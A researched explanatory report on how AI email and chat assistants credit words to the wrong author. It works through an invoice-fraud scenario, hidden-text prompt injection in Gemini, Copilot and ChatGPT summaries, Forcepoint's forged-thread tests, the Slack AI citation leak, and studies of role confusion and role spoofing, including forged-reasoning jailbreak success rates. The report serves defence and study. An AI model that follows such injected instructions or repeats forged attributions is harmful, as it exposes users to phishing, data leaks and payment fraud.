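# AI assistants as impersonation channels and what sender-authentication standards teach

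## What does an assistant do to a message, and whose name can go wrong?

An AI assistant for messages is a program that reads, sorts, summarises, answers or drafts messages for a person or a company. It is built around a large language model, which produces text by continuing, piece by piece, whatever text it receives. By late 2026 such assistants came with the major email services. In January of that year, Munis (2026) reported in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* that Gmail alone had more than 3 billion users.

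An assistant that passes on messages has to keep track of whose words they contain. When it fails, readers see words under the name of someone who did not write or say them. This misattribution can happen by accident or because an attacker arranged it. Email and telephone networks had an older version of this problem, since people could use someone else's address or number. Engineers responded with authentication, meaning technical checks on whether the owner of a phone number or a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) permitted its use. These checks have been in use long enough that their track record can inform what an assistant can honestly promise about authorship.

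Suppose a clerk in a company's finance department receives an email from a supplier about an invoice. Partway down, the supplier has pasted what looks like an earlier reply from the clerk's manager approving the payment, under the usual line with a name and a time. The clerk does not scroll that far, but she reads the summary her assistant put at the top: "Your manager approved the €18,000 payment." The manager did not send this email, and nobody has checked whether she wrote the quoted words. The supplier may have copied a real reply, reused one about a different invoice, or made it up.

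### From author to reader

The author of a message is the person or organisation whose words it carries. The sender is the party that puts it into the network, and may not be the author. For example, a mailing company sends newsletters that its clients wrote. An intermediary is anything that handles the message between sender and reader, such as a mailing list, a phone carrier or an AI assistant. *Internet Mail Architecture* (Crocker, 2009), written to give the people who run email a common vocabulary, makes much the same distinctions, with finer divisions and different labels.

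The supplier's email starts with an employee who types the text, chooses the recipients and fills in the From field. That field holds an address and a display name, which is free text that the sender can set to anything. The supplier's mail server then checks that the message is well formed and adds whatever is missing, such as the date and a unique identifier. It also attaches a second address, outside the message itself, to which other servers return mail they cannot deliver. This address is called MailFrom, a name Crocker considers misleading because the address need not identify either the author or whoever submitted the message. The email now carries two "from" addresses, and the clerk will normally see only one of them.

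Other servers may relay the message. Each adds a line to a trace of the route, and may change how the text is encoded but not what it means. The receiving server, at the clerk's company, adds its own trace line and copies the return address into the header. It may also filter the message and run the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks, which concern the sending domain. The clerk's mail program then hides nearly all of this information. According to Digital Matters' *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (2026), readers traditionally saw the sender's name, the subject line and a preview line before opening a message.

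The supplier's wording has survived intact up to this point, but the assistant now replaces the text of the thread with a new, shorter one. In the clerk's case, it keeps the amount and the approval but omits that the approval was quoted in somebody else's email. "The supplier quotes your manager as approving" becomes "your manager approved", and the clerk then adds the trust she places in her manager.

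Email had intermediaries that rewrote messages long before it had language models. Crocker calls them Mediators, and his standard example is the mailing list, which takes delivery of a message, reworks it and posts it again. A Mediator tries to preserve the original author's information but may make "meaningful changes to the message content". The network treats the result as a new message, for which the Mediator is responsible, but readers still take it as coming from the original author. Crocker also mentions a chain of Mediators that review, modify and approve a purchase request, which is similar to the clerk's situation.

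He also asks when an altered message stops being the same message. Changing the encoding leaves it the same, and so, probably, does adding a mailing list's tag to the subject line. Recipients will disagree about whether a translation is the same message. A digest of several messages is a new message. By that reasoning, an AI summary of a thread is also a new message, but it has no From line of its own, and the company whose software produced it may not accept attribution for it. *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*, a Google help page for Gmail users, warns that suggestions from Gemini, Google's AI model, "should not be attributed to Google".

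The clerk needs to separate three questions that readers easily merge: who sent the email, who wrote it, and whether what it says is true or safe to act on. The supplier sent it, and authentication can support that, but checking the supplier's domain can't show whether the manager wrote the approval quoted in the email. Whether the company should pay depends on facts outside the email. The manager may have approved the invoice by telephone, in which case the summary is right about the approval even if the supplier invented the quotation. Or she may have written the quoted words about last month's invoice, in which case the conclusion that she approved this one is false.

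### Which summaries appear without a request

Whether the clerk sees a summary depends on her mail program. Gmail shows one when a user opens a long thread. Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) reports that paying users had the feature in 2025, and that it reached free accounts in the United States in January 2026 and free accounts worldwide by June, in eight languages. The reporter, in India, was then seeing summaries on only a few threads, however. On 10 November 2026 Google (2026) began extending the summaries, along with a drafting tool called "Help me write", to all adult users of Workspace, its service for businesses and schools. Both are on by default, and administrators or users can switch them off.

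According to Google's help page, the setting that Gmail's summaries depend on is off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A clerk who pays invoices in euros probably works in the European Economic Area, so she would see a Gmail summary only if someone had turned the setting on. On a phone or tablet, she might then get summaries of single emails as well as threads. When a message contains a task with a deadline, Gmail can show the task, the date and a short summary, and a request for payment fits that description well.

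Once a user turns on Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, the Mail program shows a short summary under each unread email. According to Apple's guide for Mac users, this summary replaces the message's first lines unless the user chooses otherwise. The clerk could therefore read the assistant's version before seeing any of the supplier's own words.

Yahoo (2024) announced one-line summaries in the inbox and a bulleted summary at the top of each opened message. The evidence that these are on by default comes from outside the company. Library Freedom's leaflet *Avoiding AI* (2026), which explains how to switch them off, describes summaries on every message until the user does so. Techmesto's *Guide to Disable AI Summaries in Yahoo Mail* reports the same default in the new version of Yahoo Mail, and adds that the summary replaces the sender's subject line in the "Priority" list.

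Outlook, by contrast, summarizes an email thread only when someone presses the Summarize button. In 2025 Microsoft made that button a default for eligible users without a paid licence for Copilot, its AI assistant. The summary may include numbered citations that open the corresponding email, according to Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook*. A citation would take the clerk to the supplier's email and show her who sent the words, but she would still have to notice that the approval was a quotation.

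### Three jobs that involve names

An assistant that reports what other people wrote may summarize a message or answer questions about a whole mailbox. Gmail Live, a voice feature that began reaching Workspace accounts in the United States in October 2026, can pull details from several threads at once (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). The more threads an answer draws on, the less of their original context it keeps. If the clerk asks aloud whether anyone has approved the invoice and hears "yes, your manager", she sees no indented quotation that might make her hesitate.

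Assistants also act on requests, and whether an action is proper can depend on who requested it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a transfer of funds, which is routine when a manager asks for it and potentially catastrophic when a stranger does. Suppose the clerk's assistant were an agent, a program that can carry out tasks as well as produce text, and had permission to queue payments once a manager approves them. The mistake that produced a false sentence on her screen would then add €18,000 to a payment run, perhaps without anyone reading anything in between.

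The remaining job is writing on a user's behalf. "Help me write" produces whole drafts from a short prompt, and Apple's Smart Reply drafts an answer to an incoming email for the user to send. The recipient will attribute every word to the user, which is fair if she read the draft and agreed with it. If she sent it unread, or if the assistant sends replies by itself, her name is on statements she never considered. For example, the clerk's assistant might draft "As my manager has approved the payment, we will transfer it on Friday", and she might press send. The supplier, who may have invented the approval, would then have a genuine email from the company confirming it.

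### One stream of text, and what an attacker can put in it

A language model receives everyone's words in a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it works on. A developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role, which is a label that marks the text as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool such as a web browser or a mailbox. Software then joins the messages into one sequence, with special marker tokens to show where each role begins or ends. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The roles are also meant to indicate how much authority each message has. In the scheme that Ye and colleagues describe, the developer's system instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat material from a tool as information, never as instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the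 Model Spec* sets out a similar ranking, a "Chain of Command" in which each instruction has a level of authority. But the roles don't distinguish between people whose words arrive through the same channel. If an agent fetches the supplier's email from the clerk's mailbox, the supplier's sentences and the manager's supposed reply both arrive under the tool label. They are separated only by ordinary text that anyone can type, such as a line with a name and a time.

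Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. Someone places text in material a model will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction or as coming from a trusted source. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to social engineering, which tricks people into giving something away, and identifies the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than a blunt order to ignore previous instructions. Providers screen for prompt injection. Google says that when Gemini detects malicious content in an email, it may warn the user, leave the content out of its answer or give no answer. Models have also become harder to command by email. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison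 (2026) reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his assistant by writing to it, and that all 6,000 attempts failed.

That contest was about stealing a secret, but the clerk can be misled without any theft, and the quoted approval contains no instruction for a filter to catch. The clerk reads the same sentence whether the supplier forged the approval, hoping the summary would repeat it, or someone there pasted the wrong thread by mistake. Only the forgery would be an attack, a prompt injection in the wider sense of passing off text as a trusted person's.

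### Whose name can be borrowed

The manager's is only one of four names that the supplier's email could put to use.

- Another correspondent's. This is the clerk's case as it stands: words that reached her from the supplier appear under her manager's name.
- The user's. A line in the email could imitate a request from the clerk to her own assistant, and a draft reply could commit her to something she never decided.
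- The provider's. A summary appears in a panel that belongs to the mail service, so a warning inside it looks like the service's own. TechSpot reported in July 2025 that researchers had made a Gmail summary display a false alert about a compromised account, with a telephone number to call.
- The employer's. The supplier could add a paragraph in the style of a company notice, stating that payments under €20,000 no longer need a second signature. The employer's name is also at stake when its assistant answers customers, who will reasonably take the answer as the company's word.

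## How can a sender make an assistant credit someone else?

The supplier in the clerk's case needed no technical skill. Someone pasted a quotation into an email, and the assistant didn't mention that it was a quotation. Since 2024, researchers have shown that an attacker can cause this kind of error deliberately, often with text that the assistant processes but the reader never sees. The attacker's words then appear under the name of the assistant's provider, the correspondent, a third person or a source that the assistant cites. Most of this research comes from companies that sell email or AI security and benefit from alarming results, but some of them describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

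### What the reader sees and what the model receives

Formatted emails use HTML, the language of web pages. The file contains the words and instructions for displaying them, such as their size, their colour and whether to show them at all. The clerk's mail program follows these instructions when it displays the message. If a summariser's developers feed it the contents of the file, it gets every word, including any the clerk can't see. For example, a sentence in white letters on a white background looks like an empty line to the clerk, but the model receives it as ordinary text.

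A sender can hide text meant for the assistant in an email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four methods that the security company Barracuda often found. Some senders use styling rules to make the text invisible, or put it in comments, which are notes in the HTML that mail programs don't display. Others use characters that have no width, or Base64, an encoding that turns a sentence into a meaningless-looking string of letters and digits. A sender can also leave the text visible but put it where few people look, such as below thirty blank lines.

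Attackers also use hidden text to get past spam filters. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes widespread "hidden text salting", in which attackers add irrelevant invisible content to malicious emails so that filters misjudge them. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* mentions old newsletter copy and snippets of romance novels as padding. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) gives Barracuda's count of such emails. The senders wanted to mislead filters and had no interest in what a summary might contain, so the number doesn't measure attacks on assistants, but it does show that hiding text is easy and routine. Legitimate emails contain hidden text too, according to Cisco Talos, so a provider that rejected every message with invisible words would lose legitimate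 mail.

Even without AI, two people can see different text in the same email. Willison's *Kobold letters* describes a trick that Konstantin Weddige explained in 2024. When someone forwards a message, most mail programs place the original inside a new block of HTML. The sender can write styling rules that depend on the surrounding HTML, so that a paragraph hidden in the original appears in the forwarded copy. If the clerk's manager forwards her an email that looks harmless, the clerk might find a request to wire money that appears to come from her manager, who never saw it.

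### In the provider's name

The false alert in a Gmail summary, which TechSpot reported in July 2025, relied on hidden text. An anonymous researcher found the flaw, and Marco Figueroa publicised it for 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects reports of weaknesses in AI systems. IT Brew's *In summary, researcher demos prompt injection attack on Gemini* (2025) outlines the steps. The attacker wrote a command in white, size-zero type and labelled it as coming from an administrator. The label was just text the attacker had typed, but according to 0DIN, Gemini gave it high priority. When the recipient clicked to summarise the email, Gemini added the attacker's warning and telephone number to the summary.

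Johnivan (2025) noted in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries* that nobody involved had yet seen a verified attack on a real user. Google's defences included models that detect malicious prompts, blocks on images from outside addresses, and requests for the user's confirmation, though some were not yet fully in place. The finding is now historical evidence of what worked against one product in mid-2025.

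In March 2026 another security company, Permiso, reported similar results with Microsoft's Copilot. Its *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three ways to summarise the same kind of email: the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. When the email held little more than a blunt command, Copilot flagged it and refused to summarise. Permiso then put the command at the end of a longer, more natural business email. The Summarize button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes let fragments of the attacker's text through. The chat pane was usually more cautious, though in some mail programs it also followed the command. Teams was the most compliant, giving a normal summary followed by the attacker's addition.

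Permiso published no counts, so these results support only a rough ranking. The ranking is still useful because people don't think of Copilot as three products with different defences. If Copilot won't summarise an email in Outlook, the clerk may ask again in Teams.

The addition Permiso had in mind was a security alert about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link to "secure" the account. Readers would expect such an alert from Microsoft, and Copilot's usual formatting would make it look genuine. Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher credited with the discovery, told Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, that people who have learned to distrust suspicious emails do not distrust summaries in the same way: "The attacker just needs the assistant to speak with authority." This is plausible, and it is why the method would be worth an attacker's trouble.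 But it is a researcher's judgement, and Permiso did not report testing how readers reacted.

Permiso reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days. Microsoft began releasing fixes in February and finished on 11 March. The next day it published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

Permiso's next study, *ChatGPhish* (May 2026), tested ChatGPT's summaries of web pages that a user requests while browsing. This time the attacker did not have to send anything. The researchers added a block of text to the introductory page of a software project and asked ChatGPT to summarise the page. ChatGPT described the project correctly, then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers had chosen. Nothing on the screen marked the notice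 as text from the page. The same thing happened with an ordinary web page that Permiso hosted.

An accurate summary probably makes the false notice below it more convincing, since a reader who checks the summary against the page will find it correct. Permiso also had ChatGPT display a QR code instead of the link. A user who scans it opens the address on a phone, where the desktop browser can't warn them about a bad address.

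OpenAI's response was less decisive than Microsoft's. It received the report on 29 April and marked it "Not Reproducible" the next day because it lacked detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May, which OpenAI first classed as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published on 29 May. Based on this timeline, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded that OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the problem.

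### In the correspondent's own name

A false security alert is at least odd in the summary of a supplier's email, but a wrong number where the reader expects a number would be much harder to notice. In August 2026 Ben Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, tested whether hidden text could produce such a number.

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes an email summariser he built to be as vulnerable as possible. An Outlook add-in sent an email's headers and body to a small program, which merged them into one text and passed it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a plain instruction to summarise the email. Nothing marked which parts came from outside or warned the model to distrust them.

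He then prepared two emails that looked almost identical in Outlook. Both mentioned an invoice, a deadline and a contact named Diego Siciliani. In one, he also hid a passage with different details, which he labelled the authoritative record. There he described the visible text as an outdated draft and instructed the summariser not to mention the notice or the draft. A reader saw 537 characters of this email, while the model received 1,009. The only visible trace was extra space above the sign-off, which Gibney thought an attacker could easily remove.

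Before running the test, Gibney chose four details to look for in the summaries. He then had each email summarized ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email named the contact and gave the real deadline of 21 August. All ten summaries of the altered email left out both. They instead gave a false date of 3 September and an invoice of €46,200, more than five times the true amount. None of them mentioned that the email contained conflicting information, so a reader who relied on the summary would have had no reason to check the email. A reader who did open it would have found a different amount and no explanation.

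Gibney's ten successes in ten runs are weaker evidence than they sound, because he set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. At that setting, repeated runs on one email tend to produce much the same output, so the ten runs are closer to one observation than to ten. He used one message and one model, and his summariser had none of the usual safeguards. He expects that other models would behave similarly in such an unguarded system, but he didn't test any. He also combined the invisible text with an instruction, so it's unclear whether either would have worked alone. The experiment shows that the substitution is possible and can leave no trace in the summary, but not how often Gmail or Outlook would make the same mistake.

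Whether this counts as misattribution depends on who wrote the hidden passage. If the supplier wrote both versions, the summary correctly attributes the passage to the supplier, although the clerk was never meant to see it. The supplier could later point to the visible email and deny asking for €46,200. If a criminal altered the supplier's email, perhaps after breaking into the supplier's account, the summary attributes the criminal's words to the supplier.

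Gibney's first recommendation is to give the model only the text the reader can see. That would have defeated this attack, but his next experiment succeeded without hiding anything.

### In a third person's name

In the follow-up, published on 28 September 2026, Gibney placed a forged second message inside an email and gave it its own sender, recipient, date and subject line, so that the email looked like a thread. The genuine part concerned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice of €8,650. The forged part moved the date to 3 September and raised the amount to €46,200. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, describes three ways Gibney presented the forged part: in plain view, below thirty blank lines, or hidden. Gibney prepared each with and without an explicit instruction to the AI, which made six test emails.

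Gibney tested each email ten times. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that the false amount and date appeared in all sixty summaries, even when the forged message was visible and contained no instruction. According to Forcepoint, the false header lines had the same effect as an instruction because they indicated to the model which information was newer.

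Instructions still helped the attacker. In all three versions that had one, the four true facts that Gibney was looking for were missing from the summaries. Without an instruction, the layout made a difference. 三村 notes a result in which thirty blank lines removed half of the correct information. These omissions matter because the sixty out of sixty count includes any summary that gave the false amount, even if it also gave the true one. A summary with both amounts might prompt the clerk to look at the email, but one with only the false amount would not.

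The limits are much the same as in August. Gibney used one mail program, one screen layout, a temperature of zero and no safeguards, and he reported no results for other models. The sixty runs amount to roughly six observations. Forcepoint presented the work as a laboratory demonstration with invented data and had not seen the method used in a real attack.

Even so, this is the experiment closest to the clerk's situation. Her supplier's email also contains what looks like an earlier message, under a line with a name and a time. She could have seen all of it by scrolling down, and it contains no instructions to the assistant. Forcepoint's warning that searches for hidden text or command-like phrases will miss some attacks therefore applies fully to her email. A model that perfectly refused commands from strangers could still make this mistake by taking the pasted reply for what it appears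 to be.

Gibney's test did not cover her case, however. He measured whether a false amount and date reached the summary, not whether the summariser would credit an approval to a named manager. It seems likely that it would, because the model accepted the forged header as a sign of which message was newer.

Criminals were already forging threads to fool human readers. Sublime Security's *Fake W-9 leaves evidence of multiple financial fraud attacks* describes an invoice fraud built on a wholly invented exchange. In the first message, someone posing as an executive of the software company ServiceNow announces an invoice from a lookalike address. In the second, someone posing as an employee of the target company confirms that the invoice is expected. The second message serves the same purpose as the manager's approval in the clerk's email. An assistant could easily shorten it to "your colleague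 confirmed the invoice", in which case a forgery meant for people would have fooled the assistant too.

Baskin (2026) reports in *Key findings from the 2026 Sublime Email Threat Research Report* that in 2025, impersonation of executives, colleagues or suppliers, together with related fraud, made up nearly 32% of the email threats that Sublime Security analysed. Baskin also found that attackers were increasingly joining real conversations instead of writing to strangers. A summariser may handle these attacks even worse, since the false message takes its context from a mostly genuine thread.

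### In the name of a cited source

Some assistants, including Copilot in Outlook, can attach citations to their answers so that readers can check where a statement came from, but a citation can omit a message that shaped the answer. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor reported such a case in Slack AI, an assistant that answers questions by searching a company's messages in the workplace chat program Slack. An attacker with an account in the company's workspace could post an instruction in a public channel to influence the answer to a colleague's question. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the colleague asked for a password-like key that he had stored in a private channel. Slack AI replied with a link that would send the key to the attacker if the colleague clicked it. The citation under the answer listed the colleague's own message and omitted the attacker's.

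Slack then released a patch and said it had no evidence that anyone had gained unauthorised access to customer data. The patched flaw still shows that a useful citation must list every message that shaped the answer, including any that contained instructions for writing it. If the clerk's summary cites the supplier's email for "your manager approved the payment", she has a chance to notice the problem. If it cites a real email from her manager about another invoice, she would be better off with no citation, because she will see her manager's address and probably stop checking.

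### Real emails, fixes and victims

The attacks on assistants described so far were all demonstrations, but in October 2026 Barracuda reported that it had found the technique in real phishing. The email that Mascellino describes looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox in its From and To fields. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The message included a locked attachment and its password, along with a hidden instruction that could lead an assistant to describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. An employee who had ignored the email might then go back and open it.

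Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the summarising AI to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details. The attacker would be using the assistant's own authority to decide what deserves the clerk's attention. On a phone, where Gmail can turn a request with a deadline into a task, she might see the change of bank details as one more item on her list. A related trick, getting a company's customer-service bot to treat a message as coming from someone with special rights, needs no human reader.

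Barracuda found evidence of attempts but did not say how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino's account includes no case in which an assistant followed the instructions and a person lost money.

The documented fixes mostly address data leaks rather than misattribution. In the Copilot case, Microsoft traced contributing factors to how some programs displayed Copilot's output and handled links. Link handling matters a great deal for one of Permiso's results, in which Copilot looked up recent Teams messages and placed them in an attacker's link. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes a comparable repair in January 2026 by Superhuman, which makes an email program. When asked to summarise recent mail, its assistant had sent the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's online form. On 5 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Touil, 2026) reported that Microsoft had closed three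 more routes by which an email, even an unopened one, could make Copilot leak a company's data.

A data leak gives engineers a fairly clear target, because they can block the route the data took. When a summary contains a false sentence but no link or leaked data, they have much less to block. Blocking links and images from unknown addresses would not have helped in either of Gibney's experiments, because the attacker only wanted the assistant to report a wrong amount.

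There is little evidence of actual victims. Nobody had verified one in the Gemini case in 2025, and the Copilot researchers stressed in March 2026 that their findings did not point to widespread exploitation. In May, *How email-delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI* (Addison, 2026) still described email prompt injection as a new category of risk emerging as organisations adopted AI assistants.

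The true number could be higher, because this harm is hard to recognise afterwards. If the clerk pays the €18,000 and the approval turns out to be false, her company will probably record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. Investigators will find the forged reply in the supplier's email, but they may never ask whether she read the email or only the summary.

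## Why do language models lose track of who said what?

Gibney's summariser reported false amounts because he had planted them, but assistants also attribute words to the wrong source when nobody is trying to trick them. By December 2024, iPhones could condense several notifications from one app into a single line, and some BBC News app users saw one that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, Apple's software appeared to have summarised three separate BBC headlines and joined the results with semicolons. Users could tap the line to read the originals.

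Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) mentions another error, an alert under the BBC's logo that named the winner of a darts final before the match took place. Willison (2024) notes that a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". He believed a small model on the phone wrote the summaries.

The BBC complained in December. In January Apple promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. When critics said this was not enough, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that summaries for other apps would appear in italics.

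Apple's software correctly identified the BBC as the source of all three headlines. But the BBC had not written the words that appeared beside its logo, and the logo made them more believable. The clerk's summary has a different fault, because it names someone who may have said nothing. Assistants make both kinds of mistake when they answer questions about the news.

### Wrong sources in answers about the news

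The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied such answers with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity.

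These rates cover more than misattribution, because the journalists also counted answers that gave no sources and links that didn't support the claim beside them. A narrower measure, closer to the clerk's problem, counts answers with a claim about sources that was wrong or that the journalists couldn't verify. They found such claims in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. One Gemini answer about the Los Angeles fires repeatedly credited its points to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but none of its five links led to CBC. The study's wording may have contributed, since each question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have named the broadcaster without using its sources.

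The journalists also checked direct quotations and found significant problems, such as altered or invented wording, in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained them. In one, ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. In another case, Copilot took a Czech politician's opinions about NATO from an interview and stated them as facts. Similarly, the clerk's assistant left out that the approval was a quotation in the supplier's email.

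The journalists worked for the organisations whose reporting was at stake, so they knew the material well but also had a reason to be strict. The models are also old. ChatGPT, for example, was running GPT-4o. In the six months between an earlier BBC study and this one, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, although Gemini's sourcing barely changed. The 2025 figures shouldn't be read as current error rates, though Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting them in July 2026.

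### A simple rule that models need not learn

The news study counted errors but didn't explain them. Researchers have looked for the cause in an easier task, telling apart the roles in a chat. The right answer is always known in this task because the chat software labels each message with its role.

Only the software can insert the special tokens that mark roles in a conversation. If someone types the same characters into an email, the software breaks them into ordinary pieces of text. A model could therefore identify the role of any passage by finding the last special token before it and reading the label that follows. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues construct a tiny two-layer model that does this and prove that it makes no mistakes in conversations up to a chosen length.

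Unfortunately, worse rules do just as well on ordinary conversations. Short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data usually come from tools, so a model can mostly judge by wording. It can also look for anything that resembles a marker, whether or not it is a real one. The rules give different answers only when someone sends misleading text:

| Rule | Ordinary chat | Tool text worded like a user's | Tool text with an imitation marker | Both together |
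|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by wording | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
| Follow any marker, real or imitation | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| Follow real markers only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The tiny model shows why training may not favour the last rule. It computes a score that is positive for "user" and negative for "tool". Leaving out the weights that decide where the model looks, the score is

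(1 − *w*)*C* + *wr*

Here *C* measures how much the wording resembles a user's rather than a tool's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of how often users produce each token to how often tools do, averaged over nearby text. The label's value, *r*, is +1 for a user and −1 for a tool. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label counts relative to the wording, and *η*, also between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation marker counts when the model detects labels.

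When *w* = 1, the model follows only real markers and is always right if *η* = 0, but it can mistake an imitation for a real marker if *η* = 1. In a conversation without imitation markers, *η* has no effect on the calculation. Training adjusts a model according to the errors in its output, so those errors push *η* towards 0 only if the training data includes imitations. The construction shows that a model can get perfect results on ordinary chats while using a bad rule, though it doesn't show that commercial models work this way internally.

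### Judging the speaker by style

Ye and colleagues looked inside language models to find out which cues the models use to tell who said what. They use the term "role confusion" for cases where a model treats text as coming from a different role than the one it is labeled with. To measure this, they built role probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers a model computes at each token to estimate which role the model has assigned to that token.

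Ye and colleagues trained their probe on passages from the web, putting each one under five labels: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only what the label does to the model's internal numbers. Training on normal chats would have mixed the effects of label and style, since users' text in those chats has both a user's label and a user's style.

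They then gave four models text that real users had written, but labelled it as coming from a tool. The probe still gave a user probability between 76% and 88%, when it should have been near zero if the label were decisive, and the tool probability never passed 20%. The wording alone produced the internal signal that a user's label produces, and it outweighed the actual label. The same happened with a model's reasoning in a short conversation about gardening. The probe rated the reasoning passages 85% likely to be reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when everything was labelled as the user's.

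Style also affected what models did. Ye and colleagues took requests that models normally refuse and added forged reasoning that concluded the request was allowed. These attacks worked 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell to 10%. The quality of the argument seems to have mattered little, since absurd justifications, such as one about the colour of the user's shirt, worked nearly as well as plausible ones. The drop is therefore probably not explained by the rewritten arguments being less persuasive.

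Probe readings also predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 attempts with forged reasoning, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest readings to 90% in the group with the highest. In a separate test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. The researchers kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which explicitly said that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% to 70% as the probe rated the command more like a user's. Framings that named the user as the author made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by probe rating.

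The last result matters most for email, where a typed line naming the speaker is normal. It is weaker evidence about causes than the rewriting experiment, because a framing could raise the probe's reading and the model's compliance independently. This is less likely because higher readings went with more compliance even among framings that all named the user. The probes covered only four models, all of moderate size.

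### Wording or markers?

Ye and colleagues attribute role confusion mainly to style. Edelman and colleagues study role spoofing, in which an attacker causes this confusion on purpose, usually by imitating the user. They suspected that imitation markers also mattered, and tested style and markers separately.

In the "Who Said What" test, researchers give a model a prepared conversation, pick out a few words that occur in it only once, and ask whether the message containing those words was a tool result. In one version, they paste the text of several real messages into a single message, so that text from one role sits inside another with no markers around it. In the other, they fill the messages with random web text, so that the wording gives no clue to the role, and add imitation markers. For each model, they use whichever style of imitation works best.

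Imitation markers fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading wording hardly ever did. Wording fooled OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more often than markers did. Edelman and colleagues found that the results changed with the phrasing of the question, so the test is better evidence that both weaknesses exist than it is for any ranking of the models.

An attacker can use both cues at once. Edelman and colleagues tried this in AgentDojo, a public test environment where an agent does office tasks while someone plants malicious requests in what it reads. Models refuse some of these requests even from their own users, so a low success rate wouldn't prove that a model had detected the forgery. The researchers therefore compared that rate with how often each model carried out the same tasks when the real user asked.

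Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks for the real user and 29.7% for the forged one. Its ratio of forged to real compliance was 103.6%, though the excess over 100% is within the margin of error. The lowest ratio was 63.1%, for the older Claude Opus 4.8, which complied with 34.8% of real requests and 22.0% of forged ones. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models were above 92%. These ratios measure how much of the user's authority a forgery obtains, and are much higher than the forgeries' raw success rates, which ranged from 22% to about 62%.

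To avoid the problem of refusals, the researchers also built their own test, which draws real and forged requests from the same pool of tasks. The tasks concern bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and one is to wire an invoice total to an outside account. Five of six models carried out the forged task at least 98.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time, but in AgentDojo it had been about as easy to fool as GPT-5.4.

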